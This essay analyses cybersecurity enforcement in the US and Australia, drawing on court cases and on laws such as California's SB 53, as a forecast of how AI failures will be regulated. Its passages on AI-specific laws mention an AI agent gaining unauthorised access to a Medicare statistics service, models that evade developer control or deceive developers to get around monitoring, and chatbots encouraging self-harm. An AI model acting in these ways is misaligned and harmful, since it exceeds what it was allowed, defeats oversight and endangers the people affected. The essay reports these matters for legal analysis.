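# Cybersecurity enforcement as a guide to the enforcement of AI rules

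## The regulators, their powers and the argument from cybersecurity to AI

In cybersecurity enforcement, government regulators use their legal powers against organisations that protect computer systems and personal data poorly, or that mislead people about how well they protect them. In the United States and Australia, most cases rest on general laws about consumer protection, investor disclosure, financial licensing and privacy. These laws rarely mention specific security measures such as firewalls or passwords, and regulators, companies and courts have spent about twenty years working out what these laws require of an organisation that runs a network.

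Much of AI is at the start of the same process. A few legislatures have passed laws written for AI, but several of those laws have yet to take effect, and the American ones deal mainly with disasters. A regulator with general powers will usually be the first to handle an ordinary AI system failure, meaning harm or serious risk from what a system does or from how a company built, tested, described or supervised it. If regulators and courts will judge most AI failures first under general laws, what can we predict from how they have handled poor cybersecurity?

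### Four regulators and how their cases end

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices what American listed companies tell investors. In cybersecurity cases, it has relied on the securities laws' bans on misleading statements and on rules about internal controls, including controls meant to get important facts to the people who decide what to disclose.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has broader jurisdiction and works from a shorter text, Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. A practice is deceptive if a statement or omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh.

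The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) licenses financial firms. Section 912A of the Corporations Act sets licensees' general obligations, including adequate resources and risk management. ASIC relied on this section in its case against the bond broker FIIG Securities.

The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) enforces the Privacy Act. Australian Privacy Principle 11 requires organisations to take reasonable steps to protect the personal information they hold, and section 13G allows a civil penalty for a serious interference with privacy. The pathology company Australian Clinical Labs, which admitted its breaches, was the first to pay one.

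An enforcement action is any formal step by a regulator against a named party, whether a lawsuit, a settled order or a binding determination. A civil penalty is a sum paid to the state for breaking a law, without a criminal conviction. The four agencies obtain penalties in different ways. The SEC can settle for a penalty in an order that it issues itself. The FTC generally cannot collect one for a first breach of Section 5. It usually obtains a consent order, which is a binding order that the defendant accepts to end the case, in the US usually without admitting the allegations. If the company later breaks the order, the FTC can seek penalties for that.

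ASIC and the OAIC have to persuade a court before a company pays a civil penalty. Often the regulator and the defendant propose an agreed penalty, based on facts the defendant admits, and the judge approves or refuses it. The OAIC now has a quicker option for smaller matters. On 3 December 2026 it announced its first infringement notices, which work like fines, and its first compliance notices, which direct an organisation to put something right (OAIC 2026).

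These procedures affect how much weight to give a past case. A consent order records what the agency alleged and what the company promised, but no judge has tested the allegations. An agreed penalty comes with a judge's reasons, though the judge relies on facts the two sides agreed on.

### What the AI-specific laws cover

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, which it defines as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Large developers, those with annual revenue above US$500 million, have heavier duties. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. They may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or their own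 compliance.

The thresholds are high. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than US$1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. The definition of a critical safety incident is nearly as narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, loss of control that kills or injures someone, and a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, qualifies only if it results in death or bodily injury.

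The Attorney General's grounds for suing are narrower still. A large developer risks a civil penalty for failing to publish, failing to report, making a false statement or departing from its own framework, but not for causing the harm itself. If a company had published, followed and reported everything it should, and its model still injured a hundred people, it would answer for the injuries under some other law. Smaller frontier developers also have to publish and report, but the penalty clause mentions only large ones.

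New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), repeats California's definitions almost word for word, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) marks the two states' definitions of catastrophic risk as identical. The chart also shows that the final New York text omits a requirement relevant to blame, found in earlier wording, that the harm be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* lists the remaining differences from California, including a shorter reporting deadline, higher penalties for repeat violations and a dedicated office inside the state's Department of Financial Services.

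Illinois followed with SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. It is the first of the state laws to require yearly audits by an independent third party, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit requirements do not start until 1 January 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three statutes as a de facto national standard, since developers operate in all three states. That may be right for catastrophic risk, but the statutes change very little for everything below the threshold. The California and New York statutes both say that their duties add to those under other law and do not limit existing remedies.

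The European Union's AI Act reaches much further, but the EU has delayed the part that matters most for everyday harm. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* sets out the current timetable. Bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025, and rules for general-purpose models since August 2025. On 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers, and duties such as telling people they are talking to a chatbot began for new systems.

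The rules for "high-risk" systems, used in hiring, credit, education or policing, were due to start on that date as well. An amending regulation moved them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The first delay was mainly because the technical standards that companies would have used to show compliance were not ready. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from Slovenia's communications regulator, confirms the December 2027 date. It also confirms that new prohibitions covering AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent start on 2 December 2026. Until the high-risk rules begin, an applicant in Europe who is refused credit because of a faulty model has to rely mostly on data protection, equality and consumer law.

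Australia has no general AI statute. The closest thing to one is a disclosure duty in the Privacy Act, which starts on 10 December 2026, according to OAIC's *ADM Issues Paper* (2026) and HopgoodGanim's *The looming December 2026 privacy changes*. An organisation that uses personal information in automated decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or interests must explain this in its privacy policy. Hamilton Locke's *Transparency in automated decision-making* lists what the policy must cover: the kinds of personal information the program uses, the kinds of decisions it makes alone, and the kinds in which it does something substantially and directly related to the decision. The duty applies to ordinary software as well as AI, and to programs that only assist a human decision-maker. The OAIC has published material to help organisations prepare (*New resources on transparency for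 use of AI and automated decision-making*, 2026). The duty requires only disclosure, so a lender that accurately discloses its use of a bad credit model has complied.

In June 2026 an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) from OpenAI gained unauthorised access to a statistics service of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. The government responded on 10 November with plans for a new AI regulator and for security duties on frontier developers, according to White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* and iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*. Telecompaper's *Australia plans AI safety regulator and mandatory incident reporting* reports that the plans include rapid incident reports, independent evaluations of models, and security controls throughout development and deployment. The government had not yet set a date for a bill,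 according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026), also published on 10 November.

The boundary between general and AI-specific law is in dispute in Washington. On 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on how Section 5 applies to the outputs of AI systems. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the agency would pursue companies that steer outputs towards undisclosed objectives instead of those users request or reasonably expect. The FTC argued in its announcement that such conduct may contradict what companies tell consumers, openly or by implication, about what their systems are good for.

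The proposal carries out an executive order that directed the FTC to explain how Section 5 would override state laws requiring changes to truthful outputs. EPIC (2026), a privacy advocacy group, replied that obeying a state law is not deception and that the FTC has no authority to displace state laws in this way. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require disclosure and reporting, not altered outputs, so the theory seems unlikely to apply to them. The episode shows how far an agency may try to stretch a general prohibition when it has no AI-specific statute.

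### Four kinds of AI failure

"AI failure" covers events with little in common, and the cybersecurity record will fit some of them better than others.

Of the incidents AI can cause, a data leak most resembles an ordinary breach. For example, an employee might paste patient files into a public chatbot, or a customer-service assistant might show one customer another's account. The harm is the same as in an ordinary breach, since personal information ends up in the wrong hands, but it can get there by a new route. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks and insurers, found that firms had not yet adapted their access controls to AI agents.

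An AI system can hurt someone without an intruder or a leak, by doing what its operator set it to do. For example, a chatbot may encourage a teenager to harm himself, or a model may refuse loans to people who should have had them. Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *The evolution of regulatory enforcement* notes that the FTC has opened an inquiry, a step short of enforcement action, into how seven companies evaluate the harm that their chatbots may do as companions, particularly to children and teenagers.

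Regulators acted early against companies that falsely said their products used AI or could do things they could not. A company can make such claims even if its system never malfunctions. Allens' *2024 regulatory enforcement trends and what they mean for the year ahead* reports five FTC actions in a single sweep, including one over an "AI lawyer" service, and SEC charges against two investment advisers over statements about their use of AI. False claims of this kind were the main subject of the FTC's earlier AI work, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026). California's and New York's bans on false statements would not cover most of these claims, because the bans apply only to statements about catastrophic risk and a developer's framework.

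A system can also act against outsiders, as in the Medicare intrusion. The victim may never have bought the product, invested in the company or given it any data. Under SB 53, an intrusion that causes no physical injury and less than US$1 billion in damage is not a critical safety incident, unless the model also deceived its developer in the way the definition describes.

These categories are rough. Allens lists ASIC's cases against insurers over pricing algorithms among the actions on AI harms, which suggests harmful decisions, but ASIC alleged that the insurers had misled customers about discounts. The OAIC's facial recognition cases, which began with how companies collected images of people's faces, do not fit neatly into any of the categories.

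### The argument in four premises

The case for treating cybersecurity enforcement as a guide to AI can be put as an argument with four premises.

1. The same general duties apply. A company whose AI system fails will face the questions that a company with a poorly secured network faces now: whether it took reasonable steps, kept adequate risk management, dealt fairly with consumers and told investors the truth. ASIC and APRA already take this position. According to Gilbert + Tobin, both regard existing obligations as covering AI, neither is proposing additional requirements for now, and both are prepared to enforce the ones they have.

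2. Failures come to light in the same way. Data breaches surface because intruders demand ransoms or publish what they stole, because customers notice fraud, and because the law obliges companies to notify. The argument assumes that AI failures leave comparable traces, and that somebody has a duty or a motive to speak up.

3. Fault can be shown and attributed in the same way. In a typical breach case the regulator compares the company's security with recognised practice, identifies what was missing, and holds the company responsible because the data or the network was in its charge. For AI there would have to be a similar yardstick and a similarly obvious defendant. The RAISE Act leaves room for a contest on the second point, since it preserves a large developer's right to argue that another person, entity or factor was responsible.

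4. The same institutions respond with the same incentives. Agencies with limited staff pick their cases, companies weigh the cost of a settlement against the cost of a fight, and courts approve most of what the parties bring them. The argument assumes that this pattern persists when the defendant is an AI developer, and that newcomers such as New York's office or the proposed Australian regulator do not alter it much.

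If all four premises hold, the standards, penalties and delays in the cybersecurity record are a reasonable forecast of what AI companies should expect. Each premise can also fail on its own, which would make a particular part of the forecast wrong. For example, if the duties carry over to AI but the failures stay hidden, the old cases would still show how a court is likely to rule, but they would greatly overstate how often courts would get to rule. A premise may also hold for one kind of failure and not another, so what is true of a chatbot that leaks medical records may not be true of an agent that breaks into a stranger's server.

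## Adequate and reasonable security in the Australian judgments

If general duties already cover AI, a company that runs an AI system needs to know what those duties require in practice. Australian cybersecurity law offers a fairly complete example. Between 2022 and 2026, three Federal Court judgments connected two general duties to specific controls, down to the number of days for installing a critical update. The duties were the financial licensee's duty of adequacy and the Privacy Act's duty to take reasonable steps. In all three cases, however, the company had admitted the breach before the judge ruled.

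### RI Advice: cyber risk as a licence matter

ASIC (2026) counts its case against RI Advice as its first cybersecurity enforcement action. RI Advice held a financial services licence and provided advice through independently owned practices that it authorised to work under that licence. From May 2018, those practices served at least 60,000 retail clients.

The Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v RI Advice Group Pty Ltd* (2022) lists nine incidents at the practices between June 2014 and May 2020. In the first, someone hacked an adviser's email account and asked five clients to transfer money, and one sent about A$50,000. In the worst, an intruder had access to a practice's server for several months and compromised the personal information of several thousand clients. After the incidents, RI Advice made inquiries and found computers without current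 antivirus software, practices that kept no backups, and employees who shared passwords.

A company can be in breach while it is improving its security. RI Advice ran training sessions, had a process for reporting incidents and put security terms in its contracts with the practices. After a new owner took over in October 2018, it hired outside specialists and began a programme to raise standards across the network. For the later years, it admitted mainly that it had been too slow, taking until August 2021 to get the measures working at most practices. Justice Rofe found it in breach from 15 May 2018, the day it learned of the long intrusion, to 5 August 2021.

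Justice Rofe relied on two parts of section 912A. One requires a licensee to do all things necessary to provide its services "efficiently, honestly and fairly", and the other requires adequate risk management systems. The judge reasoned that cybersecurity risk is a significant risk of running a financial business, so a licensee has to manage it like any other. A licensee cannot eliminate the risk, but adequate documentation and controls can reduce it to an acceptable level. ASIC did not have to show dishonesty, and never alleged any. It also did not have to show that RI Advice had broken some other law, because the licence standard itself creates the obligation.

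Little in this reasoning is specific to computer intrusions. An advice firm that lets a language model draft its recommendations adds a significant risk to the same business, and it would struggle to argue that its licence duties do not cover the model's errors.

The two sides disagreed about who sets the standard. ASIC quoted an older case under which a licensee was inefficient if it fell short of the performance "that the public is entitled to expect". RI Advice objected that public expectation was the wrong test for risk management, and Justice Rofe agreed. The public may expect a licensee to have adequate cybersecurity, she wrote, but this "says nothing of the content". Public expectation works better for matters such as charging fees for no service, which any customer can judge. In a technical field, the standard is that of a reasonable person qualified in the field. The court still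 decides what is adequate, probably with the help of expert evidence.

Some questions about AI failures need technical expertise and others do not. Nobody needs a specialist to see that a chatbot should not encourage a teenager to self-harm. Whether the company tested for that danger well enough is a technical question, and on Justice Rofe's approach a court would want to hear from people who test models professionally.

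ASIC sued RI Advice in August 2020, seeking a civil penalty, and its statement of claim eventually ran to more than 250 pages. The case settled just before the trial, which was due to start on 4 April 2022. RI Advice paid no penalty, but it admitted breaching the two duties, paid A$750,000 towards ASIC's costs and agreed to have an expert look for remaining gaps. The court's declarations covered the general duties but not subsection 912A(5A), which attaches civil penalties to breaches of those duties.

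### FIIG: adequacy becomes a list

The bond broker FIIG Securities controlled roughly A$3 billion to A$3.7 billion of its clients' assets and held their passport and bank account details and tax file numbers. In May 2023, intruders downloaded about 385 gigabytes of data from its servers. The breach affected about 18,000 clients, according to *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v FIIG Securities Limited*, a note on the case by the law firm Moray & Agnew. FIIG admitted that its security had been inadequate since March 2019, and in February 2026 the court approved an agreed penalty of A$2.5 million.

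In *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v FIIG Securities Limited* (2026), Justice Derrington of the Federal Court of Australia began by saying that a successful attack does not necessarily show that a company failed in its obligations, because some attackers are backed by hostile states and no company could stop every one of them. ASIC and FIIG agreed only that adequate measures would have given FIIG an "increased chance" of detecting the attack and preventing some or all of the theft.

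FIIG breached its obligations by having inadequate defences over four years, and the attack brought this to ASIC's attention. The same reasoning would help a company whose AI model gives one terrible answer, since a single bad output proves little about how carefully the company built or supervised the system. It would also expose a company to liability if its supervision is poor, even if its model has not yet hurt anyone.

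To decide what FIIG should have had in place, the judge accepted five factors that the parties had agreed on:

- the nature of its business, including its size and resources
- the personal information it held
- the value of the assets it held and the funds it advised on
- the magnitude and potential consequences of the cybersecurity risks
- its contractual obligations to clients

Under the last factor, a company's promises can raise the standard it must meet. FIIG's custody terms assured clients that it had "computer systems which are secure".

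The agreed list of FIIG's failings describes the missing security measures precisely enough to show what the parties thought adequate, whereas the five factors do not specify which measures to install.

| Area | Measure the parties treated as adequate | What FIIG did |
|---|---|---|
| Software updates | Install critical and high-importance patches within 30 days, medium ones within 90 days and others within 12 months | Left the known flaw EternalBlue unpatched from at least March 2019 to February 2023, and BlueKeep from May 2019 to May 2023 |
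| Looking for weaknesses | Scan the network and devices for vulnerabilities, and run penetration tests (simulated attacks) at least yearly | Never scanned its network; ran penetration tests only in about February 2023 |
| Remote access | Require multi-factor authentication, meaning a second proof of identity besides a password | Had none for remote users from late 2022 |
| Alerts | Have a skilled person check security alerts every day | Installed detection software on some machines, but did not check its alerts daily |
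| Powerful accounts | Use passwords of at least 14 characters, store them securely and keep these accounts for special tasks | Kept passwords in files on its network and used the accounts for ordinary work too |
| Training | Train all employees every year on the main risks | Told new staff that its policies existed and sent two emails about phishing or spam in 2022 |
| Incident response | Keep a plan for handling an attack and test it yearly | Had no such plan until about January 2023 |

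Justice Derrington wrote that the appropriate level of security appears "inferentially" from this list. We can infer that security with all these gaps was inadequate for a firm of FIIG's size holding its clients' money, but not whether a firm that took 45 days to apply a critical patch and did everything else properly would also have fallen short.

FIIG also breached its duty to have adequate resources. It employed between 9 and 14 IT staff, but they had neither the security skills nor enough time outside their other work to put the measures in place. The chief operating officer had operational responsibility for security. A firm that gives AI oversight to an IT team with no experience of it and no spare time would have much the same problem.

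The remaining breach concerned risk management. ASIC could show it without defining good security, because FIIG had written security policies and had not fully carried them out. The parties agreed that FIIG's controls had also been inadequate in themselves, but they left this out of the declaration on risk management, so the declared breach rests entirely on FIIG's failure to implement the controls it had chosen.

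This may be the most useful part of the case for a regulator facing an AI failure, because the company's own policy gives the regulator a standard to apply even where specialists still disagree about proper testing or supervision. If an advice firm's policy required a human adviser to check every recommendation a model drafts, and the logs showed that nobody opened most of them, ASIC would need the policy, the logs and very little expert evidence. California's SB 53 similarly penalises a large developer for departing from its own published framework. A firm could try to protect itself by writing a less demanding policy, but it would then have to defend that policy as adequate.

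### Australian Clinical Labs: what reasonable steps means

The licence duties bind only financial licensees. The Privacy Act covers much more of the economy, but no court had interpreted its security principle until October 2025. MinterEllison's *Landmark decision* notes that the Act was 37 years old by then and that the Federal Court had considered its provisions in very few cases.

Australian Clinical Labs was one of the country's largest private hospital pathology businesses. On 19 December 2021 it bought the assets of Medlab, a smaller company whose work included prenatal genetic testing and tests for sexually transmitted diseases. About ten weeks later, a ransomware gang called the Quantum Group attacked Medlab's computers. The gang took 86 gigabytes of data, including health information about more than 223,000 people, and the data later appeared on the dark web.

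*Australian Information Commissioner v Australian Clinical Labs Limited (No 2)* (2025), a Federal Court of Australia judgment, records that Medlab's systems had weak authentication and no file encryption. One server ran a version of Windows that Microsoft had stopped supporting in January 2020, and the firewalls kept logs for only an hour. Clinical Labs had not found some of these weaknesses before it bought the business. The employee who first led the response to the cyberattack had no training in handling one.

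There was no earlier decision on the principle, so Justice Halley began with its wording. It requires an organisation to take "such steps as are reasonable in the circumstances" to stop people from seeing, changing or releasing personal information without permission. He read this as an objective standard and saw no reason to read "circumstances" narrowly. They could include the sensitivity of the information, the harm its disclosure might do, the organisation's size and sophistication, the threats around it and any earlier attacks on it. These factors overlap considerably with those in FIIG, although FIIG also involved contractual promises, which were not a factor here.

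Justice Halley interpreted "reasonable steps" using cases on similarly worded duties, mostly under the Corporations Act. Courts in those cases asked what a reasonable person in the company's position would do, and expected the answer to vary with the complexity of the business. They looked at the whole framework of systems, policies and procedures rather than at any one measure. A company did not have to find the best possible steps or take every reasonable one, and there was no "one true path". But it could not delegate the job and do nothing more, which counted against Clinical Labs because it had relied heavily on an outside security firm.

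Under this approach, a company could leave out a control that appears on a popular checklist and still comply, if its other measures covered the same risk. A regulator would need to show that the arrangements as a whole fell short. Clinical Labs had little basis for arguing that its arrangements were adequate, since it admitted ten separate weaknesses in its ability to detect and respond to an attack, on top of the defects in Medlab's systems.

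The court declared that Clinical Labs' breach began on 19 December 2021, the day of the purchase. It allowed no grace period, although Clinical Labs had planned to move Medlab's systems into its own by 30 June 2022. A company that buys a business with a badly secured chatbot should probably assume it is responsible for the patients' or customers' data from the first day.

A penalty also required a "serious" interference with privacy, but the Act did not define "serious". Justice Halley again borrowed from company law, where judges had treated a serious breach as one that is "grave or significant". Whether a breach is serious depends on the nature of the conduct and how far it departed from the required standard. He found the interference serious in this case because the amount and sensitivity of the health information, the extent of the weaknesses and the reliance on the contractor had significantly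 raised the risk of exposure.

None of those reasons depended on proof that a particular patient had lost money or suffered distress. This would matter for AI, where a system can expose a great many people slightly and leave few of them able to show what it cost them. (The court also found serious breaches in how the company assessed the attack and how late it reported it.)

The security principle fits only some AI failures. If a hospital's chatbot shows one patient another patient's test results, that is an unauthorised disclosure, and a court could ask the questions Justice Halley asked. If the chatbot misreads a patient's own results and tells her she is healthy, the error may be far more dangerous, but it is not a security failure in this sense. The licence duties could cover bad advice as well as leaked data, but only at a firm that holds a financial licence. A developer that only sells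 a model to such a firm would not ordinarily need a licence.

### What agreed facts do to the precedents

No judge in these three cases heard a company argue that its security had been good enough. RI Advice, the leading judgment on the need for expert evidence, is the clearest example. Justice Rofe held that experts should inform the assessment of adequacy, and both sides had commissioned expert reports for the trial. But the evidence before her consisted of the agreed statement of facts, so she never had to choose between experts.

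In FIIG, Justice Derrington took both the facts and the summary of the law largely from the parties' joint submissions, and made the orders on the day of the hearing. In Clinical Labs, the judgment came nine days after the hearing.

Before making orders that the parties have agreed on, an Australian court has to satisfy itself that the facts support the breach and that the orders are appropriate. But under the principles that Justice Rofe applied, a court should examine a settlement between properly advised parties with "a degree of restraint", and the High Court has called it "highly desirable" for a judge to accept an agreed penalty once persuaded that it is appropriate.

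The settlements also influenced which breaches the courts declared. ASIC first alleged that RI Advice had breached six provisions, but RI Advice admitted breaching only two. The Information Commissioner first alleged that Clinical Labs had failed to protect data from May 2021 to September 2022, but the declared period runs only from December 2021 to July 2022. In FIIG, the parties agreed to leave one admitted failing out of a declaration. There may have been good reasons for each change, but the final orders are an imperfect guide to the law because they are partly the result of negotiation.

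The judgments have more authority on some points than on others. Three judges, including the one in the Fortnum case described below, have now accepted that cybersecurity falls within the licence duties, so that point looks secure. The role of experts has firmer support than most of the record, because RI Advice argued that point and won. Justice Halley drew the reading of "reasonable steps" from the text and earlier cases, and another judge would probably start from it, although Clinical Labs had no reason to press for a narrower one.

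FIIG is weaker authority for the specific controls. Nobody disputed the 30-day limit for critical patches, and a case ordinarily carries little weight on an undisputed point. A future defendant could call an expert to testify that firms of its size normally take 60 days, and FIIG would not prevent a judge from agreeing.

In July 2025, ASIC sued Fortnum Private Wealth, which, like RI Advice, licensed a network of advice practices (ASIC 2025). For a while the case looked likely to supply the missing argument. Late that year the court was still setting timetables for filing evidence.

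ASIC's *Originating Process* (2025), the court filing setting out its allegations, focused on a policy that Fortnum introduced in April 2021. Practices had to complete a self-assessment and then confirm in writing which measures they had adopted. By the September deadline, about 44 per cent had completed the assessment and 11 per cent had provided the confirmation, and ASIC alleged that Fortnum took no steps to make the rest comply. A practice that answered "no" to a question about its security did not have to change anything. The Essential Eight, the Australian Cyber Security Centre's list of basic protective measures, was optional.

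ASIC alleged that in mid-2022 Fortnum concluded that its minimum requirements were too lax, stopped enforcing them and spent about a year writing new ones. During that year, intruders stole and published data on up to 9,828 clients of one practice. Fortnum had no employee with specialist knowledge of cybersecurity and, according to ASIC, had not hired a consultant to help write the policy.

A trial could have settled whether a licensee can rely on its practices to assess themselves, whether it needs its own security expert or can use a consultant, and whether the Essential Eight is a minimum or one sensible option among several. Companies will soon face similar questions about AI, since many will supervise it through questionnaires that their own business units fill in.

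Instead, Fortnum admitted that it had failed to manage cybersecurity risk adequately. On 12 October 2026, Justice Black of the New South Wales Supreme Court approved an agreed penalty of A$1.35 million, and Fortnum also had to pay A$250,000 towards ASIC's costs. *Fortnum Private Wealth handed AU$1.35m fine for cybersecurity failures* (Brearley, 2026) quotes the judge as accepting that the conduct was not deliberate and that Fortnum had cooperated. ASIC's chair, Sarah Court, described the result as the regulator's third against a licensee over cybersecurity, after RI Advice and FIIG. All three companies admitted their breaches.

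The newest judgment followed the same course under a different law. In November 2026 the Federal Court approved an A$8 million penalty against Bendigo and Adelaide Bank, in a case that the prudential regulator APRA brought over a 2023 attack. The bank had agreed to the amount before APRA sued, according to *Bendigo Bank hit with $8m penalty over Alliance Bank cyber breach* (Martin, 2026). The hacker got into roughly 257 customer accounts and made unauthorised transactions worth about A$490,000.

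The court found weak checks on customers' identity and no systematic testing, but the breach was that the bank had to record what each of its senior people was responsible for and left out the IT operations of its Alliance Bank network. A bank could easily make the same mistake with an AI system that several departments use but none is responsible for.

Standards set by settlement are probably less of a worry in cybersecurity than they would be in AI. Multi-factor authentication and prompt patching were familiar advice long before ASIC and FIIG wrote them into an agreed statement, so the parties had limited room to invent a standard. AI practice is newer and less established. If the first company sued over a badly supervised model agrees to a list of what it should have done, other companies may treat that list as the law, although they had no say in it and no judge heard arguments against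 it.

A defendant with enough at stake might still insist on a trial. When Clinical Labs lost, the OAIC was also suing the health insurer Medibank and the telecommunications company Optus over breaches that, according to MinterEllison, each affected more than 9.5 million people. Breaches that large would give either company a strong reason to argue about what "reasonable steps" requires.

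## Poor security as an unfair practice: the FTC's cases and their limits

The Australian statutes at least refer to adequate risk management and reasonable steps. Section 5 of the FTC Act mentions neither of these, nor security, because Congress wrote it in 1914 to stop unfair competition. A Senate committee considered listing the unfair practices but decided that businesses would invent others. In 1938 Congress extended the ban to practices that harm consumers, and in 2005 the FTC began using it against companies whose poor security had let hackers take customers' data.

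The FTC built its security standard one company at a time, although it could in theory have written a rule first. *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (Solove and Hartzog, 2014) attributes this to the procedure for most Section 5 rules, which requires the agency to investigate a whole industry and hold public hearings with cross-examination. By 2010, the FTC had not attempted this for 32 years.

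### The unfairness test, element by element

Under an older version of the test, the FTC considered, among other things, whether a practice was immoral or unscrupulous. In the 1970s it used that test to try to ban advertising to children, and Congress cut off the agency's funding for several days. In 1980 the FTC retreated to the present test, under which a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Congress wrote this test into the FTC Act in 1994. The FTC does not have to show bad intent.

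Injury is easy to show when thieves use the data they steal. In its case against the hotel company Wyndham, the FTC alleged at least US$10.6 million in fraudulent charges after hackers took card details from more than 619,000 people. That is only about US$17 each, but small losses to many people can add up to a substantial injury. The FTC can also act before anyone loses money, because the statute covers practices that are "likely" to cause such injury.

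Consumers can rarely avoid the injury, because a guest who hands over a credit card cannot inspect the hotel's servers. The FTC added that Wyndham's privacy policy promised "industry standard practices", so guests had no reason to book elsewhere. A false promise can therefore help prove an unfair practice as well as a deceptive one.

The FTC considers whether security was "reasonable" under the last element. Better security costs money, and customers end up paying some of it, so the agency has to weigh that cost against the harm that better security would prevent. The Atlantic Council's *"Reasonable" cybersecurity in forty-seven cases*, a study of FTC cases from 2002 to 2024, shows how the agency usually argues this. The FTC points to public warnings, as in its case against the clothing company Guess, where it noted that experts had warned about attacks on web applications since at least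 1997. It also points to cheap fixes, because a company that skips one saves little money to weigh against the harm. TRENDnet, which sold internet-connected cameras, could have protected its users' login details with free software available since 2008.

The standard changes as security advice changes. In four complaints between 2008 and 2011, the FTC faulted companies for not making people change their passwords regularly. In 2016 the agency published advice to rethink that practice, because research suggested it did not improve security, and none of the later complaints in the study mentions regular password changes. A company that used the complaints as a checklist in 2010 would have adopted a measure the FTC later gave up on. AI testing methods are newer than passwords, so a checklist drawn from early AI cases would probably go out of date faster.

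### Wyndham: how a company can know what "reasonable" means

Wyndham licensed its name to about 90 independently owned hotels and ran the network that connected them. According to the FTC, hotels stored card numbers in readable text, and at least one used "micros", the name of the software's developer, as both username and password. Hackers broke into the network three times in 2008 and 2009. The second time, Wyndham did not notice for two months, until guests complained about fraudulent charges.

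In *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015), the Third Circuit appeals court ruled on Wyndham's request to dismiss the case before trial, so the judges assumed that the FTC's allegations were true. Wyndham warned that if the FTC could police its network, the agency could also sue supermarkets that were careless about banana peels. Judge Ambro replied that a supermarket where 619,000 customers slipped on peels would hardly deserve immunity.

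Wyndham also argued that Congress would not have passed three narrower laws on data protection if the FTC already had a general power. The court answered that those laws did other useful things, such as requiring the FTC to write rules or making it easier to do so. A developer could make the same argument if Congress passes an AI statute, but it would probably fail unless the new law conflicted with the general power.

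The objection about fair notice was more serious. The US Constitution does not allow the government to punish people under a law too vague for them to know what it prohibits. Wyndham argued that it could not have known which measures the FTC required, because the agency had no security rule, and that it was entitled to know this with "ascertainable certainty".

The court's answer depended on who was interpreting the statute. Courts demand that much certainty when they defer to an agency's reading of the law, because an agency may choose any reasonable reading and may change it under a new president. But Wyndham had insisted, seven times by the court's count, that the FTC had produced no interpretation worth deferring to. In that case, the judges reasoned, they were reading a statute for themselves, and Wyndham was entitled only to fair notice of what the statute meant. It was enough that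 the company could reasonably foresee that a court might find its conduct unfair. (In 2024, in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, the Supreme Court told courts to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes, so a company today would probably face the looser test too.)

Wyndham had plenty of warning by that measure. The FTC had accused it of having no firewalls at critical points in its network, rather than weak ones. In 2007 the agency had published a guide for businesses that advised against many of Wyndham's practices. It had also published complaints against other companies, and the court printed a table matching the allegations against Wyndham with those in a 2006 case against CardSystems Solutions. The judges wrote that the risk of liability should have been "painfully clear" after the second attack.

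This is a convincing answer to Wyndham, but it would not help a company with mediocre security much. The judges accepted that some cases would be borderline and held that a company has no right to a law precise enough to remove them. An AI company that released a chatbot without testing it at all would be in Wyndham's position, and so would one that ignored a second incident of the same kind. A company that tested for two weeks when some experts recommend two months would have a better argument that it lacked fair notice.

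No court ever decided whether Wyndham's security was unfair. The company settled in December 2015, without a fine or an admission.

### LabMD: a standard too vague for an order

LabMD was a cancer-testing laboratory. Someone, probably its billing manager, installed the file-sharing program LimeWire on her work computer against company policy, which exposed a file containing the Social Security numbers and other details of 9,300 people. A security company called Tiversa downloaded the file in February 2008. After LabMD refused to buy its services, Tiversa arranged in 2009 for the FTC to receive the file. No evidence emerged that an identity thief had seen it.

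The FTC brought an administrative case against LabMD in 2013. The judge dismissed the complaint because the FTC had not proved that LabMD's security had caused substantial injury or was likely to. The FTC's commissioners, who hear appeals from that judge, reversed him in July 2016. They held that disclosing the file was itself an injury to privacy, and that leaving it exposed was likely to cause further harm. They ordered LabMD to run a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information.

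LabMD appealed to the Eleventh Circuit and won in *Labmd, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n* (2018). The judges assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD had negligently invaded its patients' privacy and that this was unfair, so they did not decide whether exposure alone counts as substantial injury. That question still matters for AI, since a chatbot may reveal someone's medical history to a stranger who does nothing with it.

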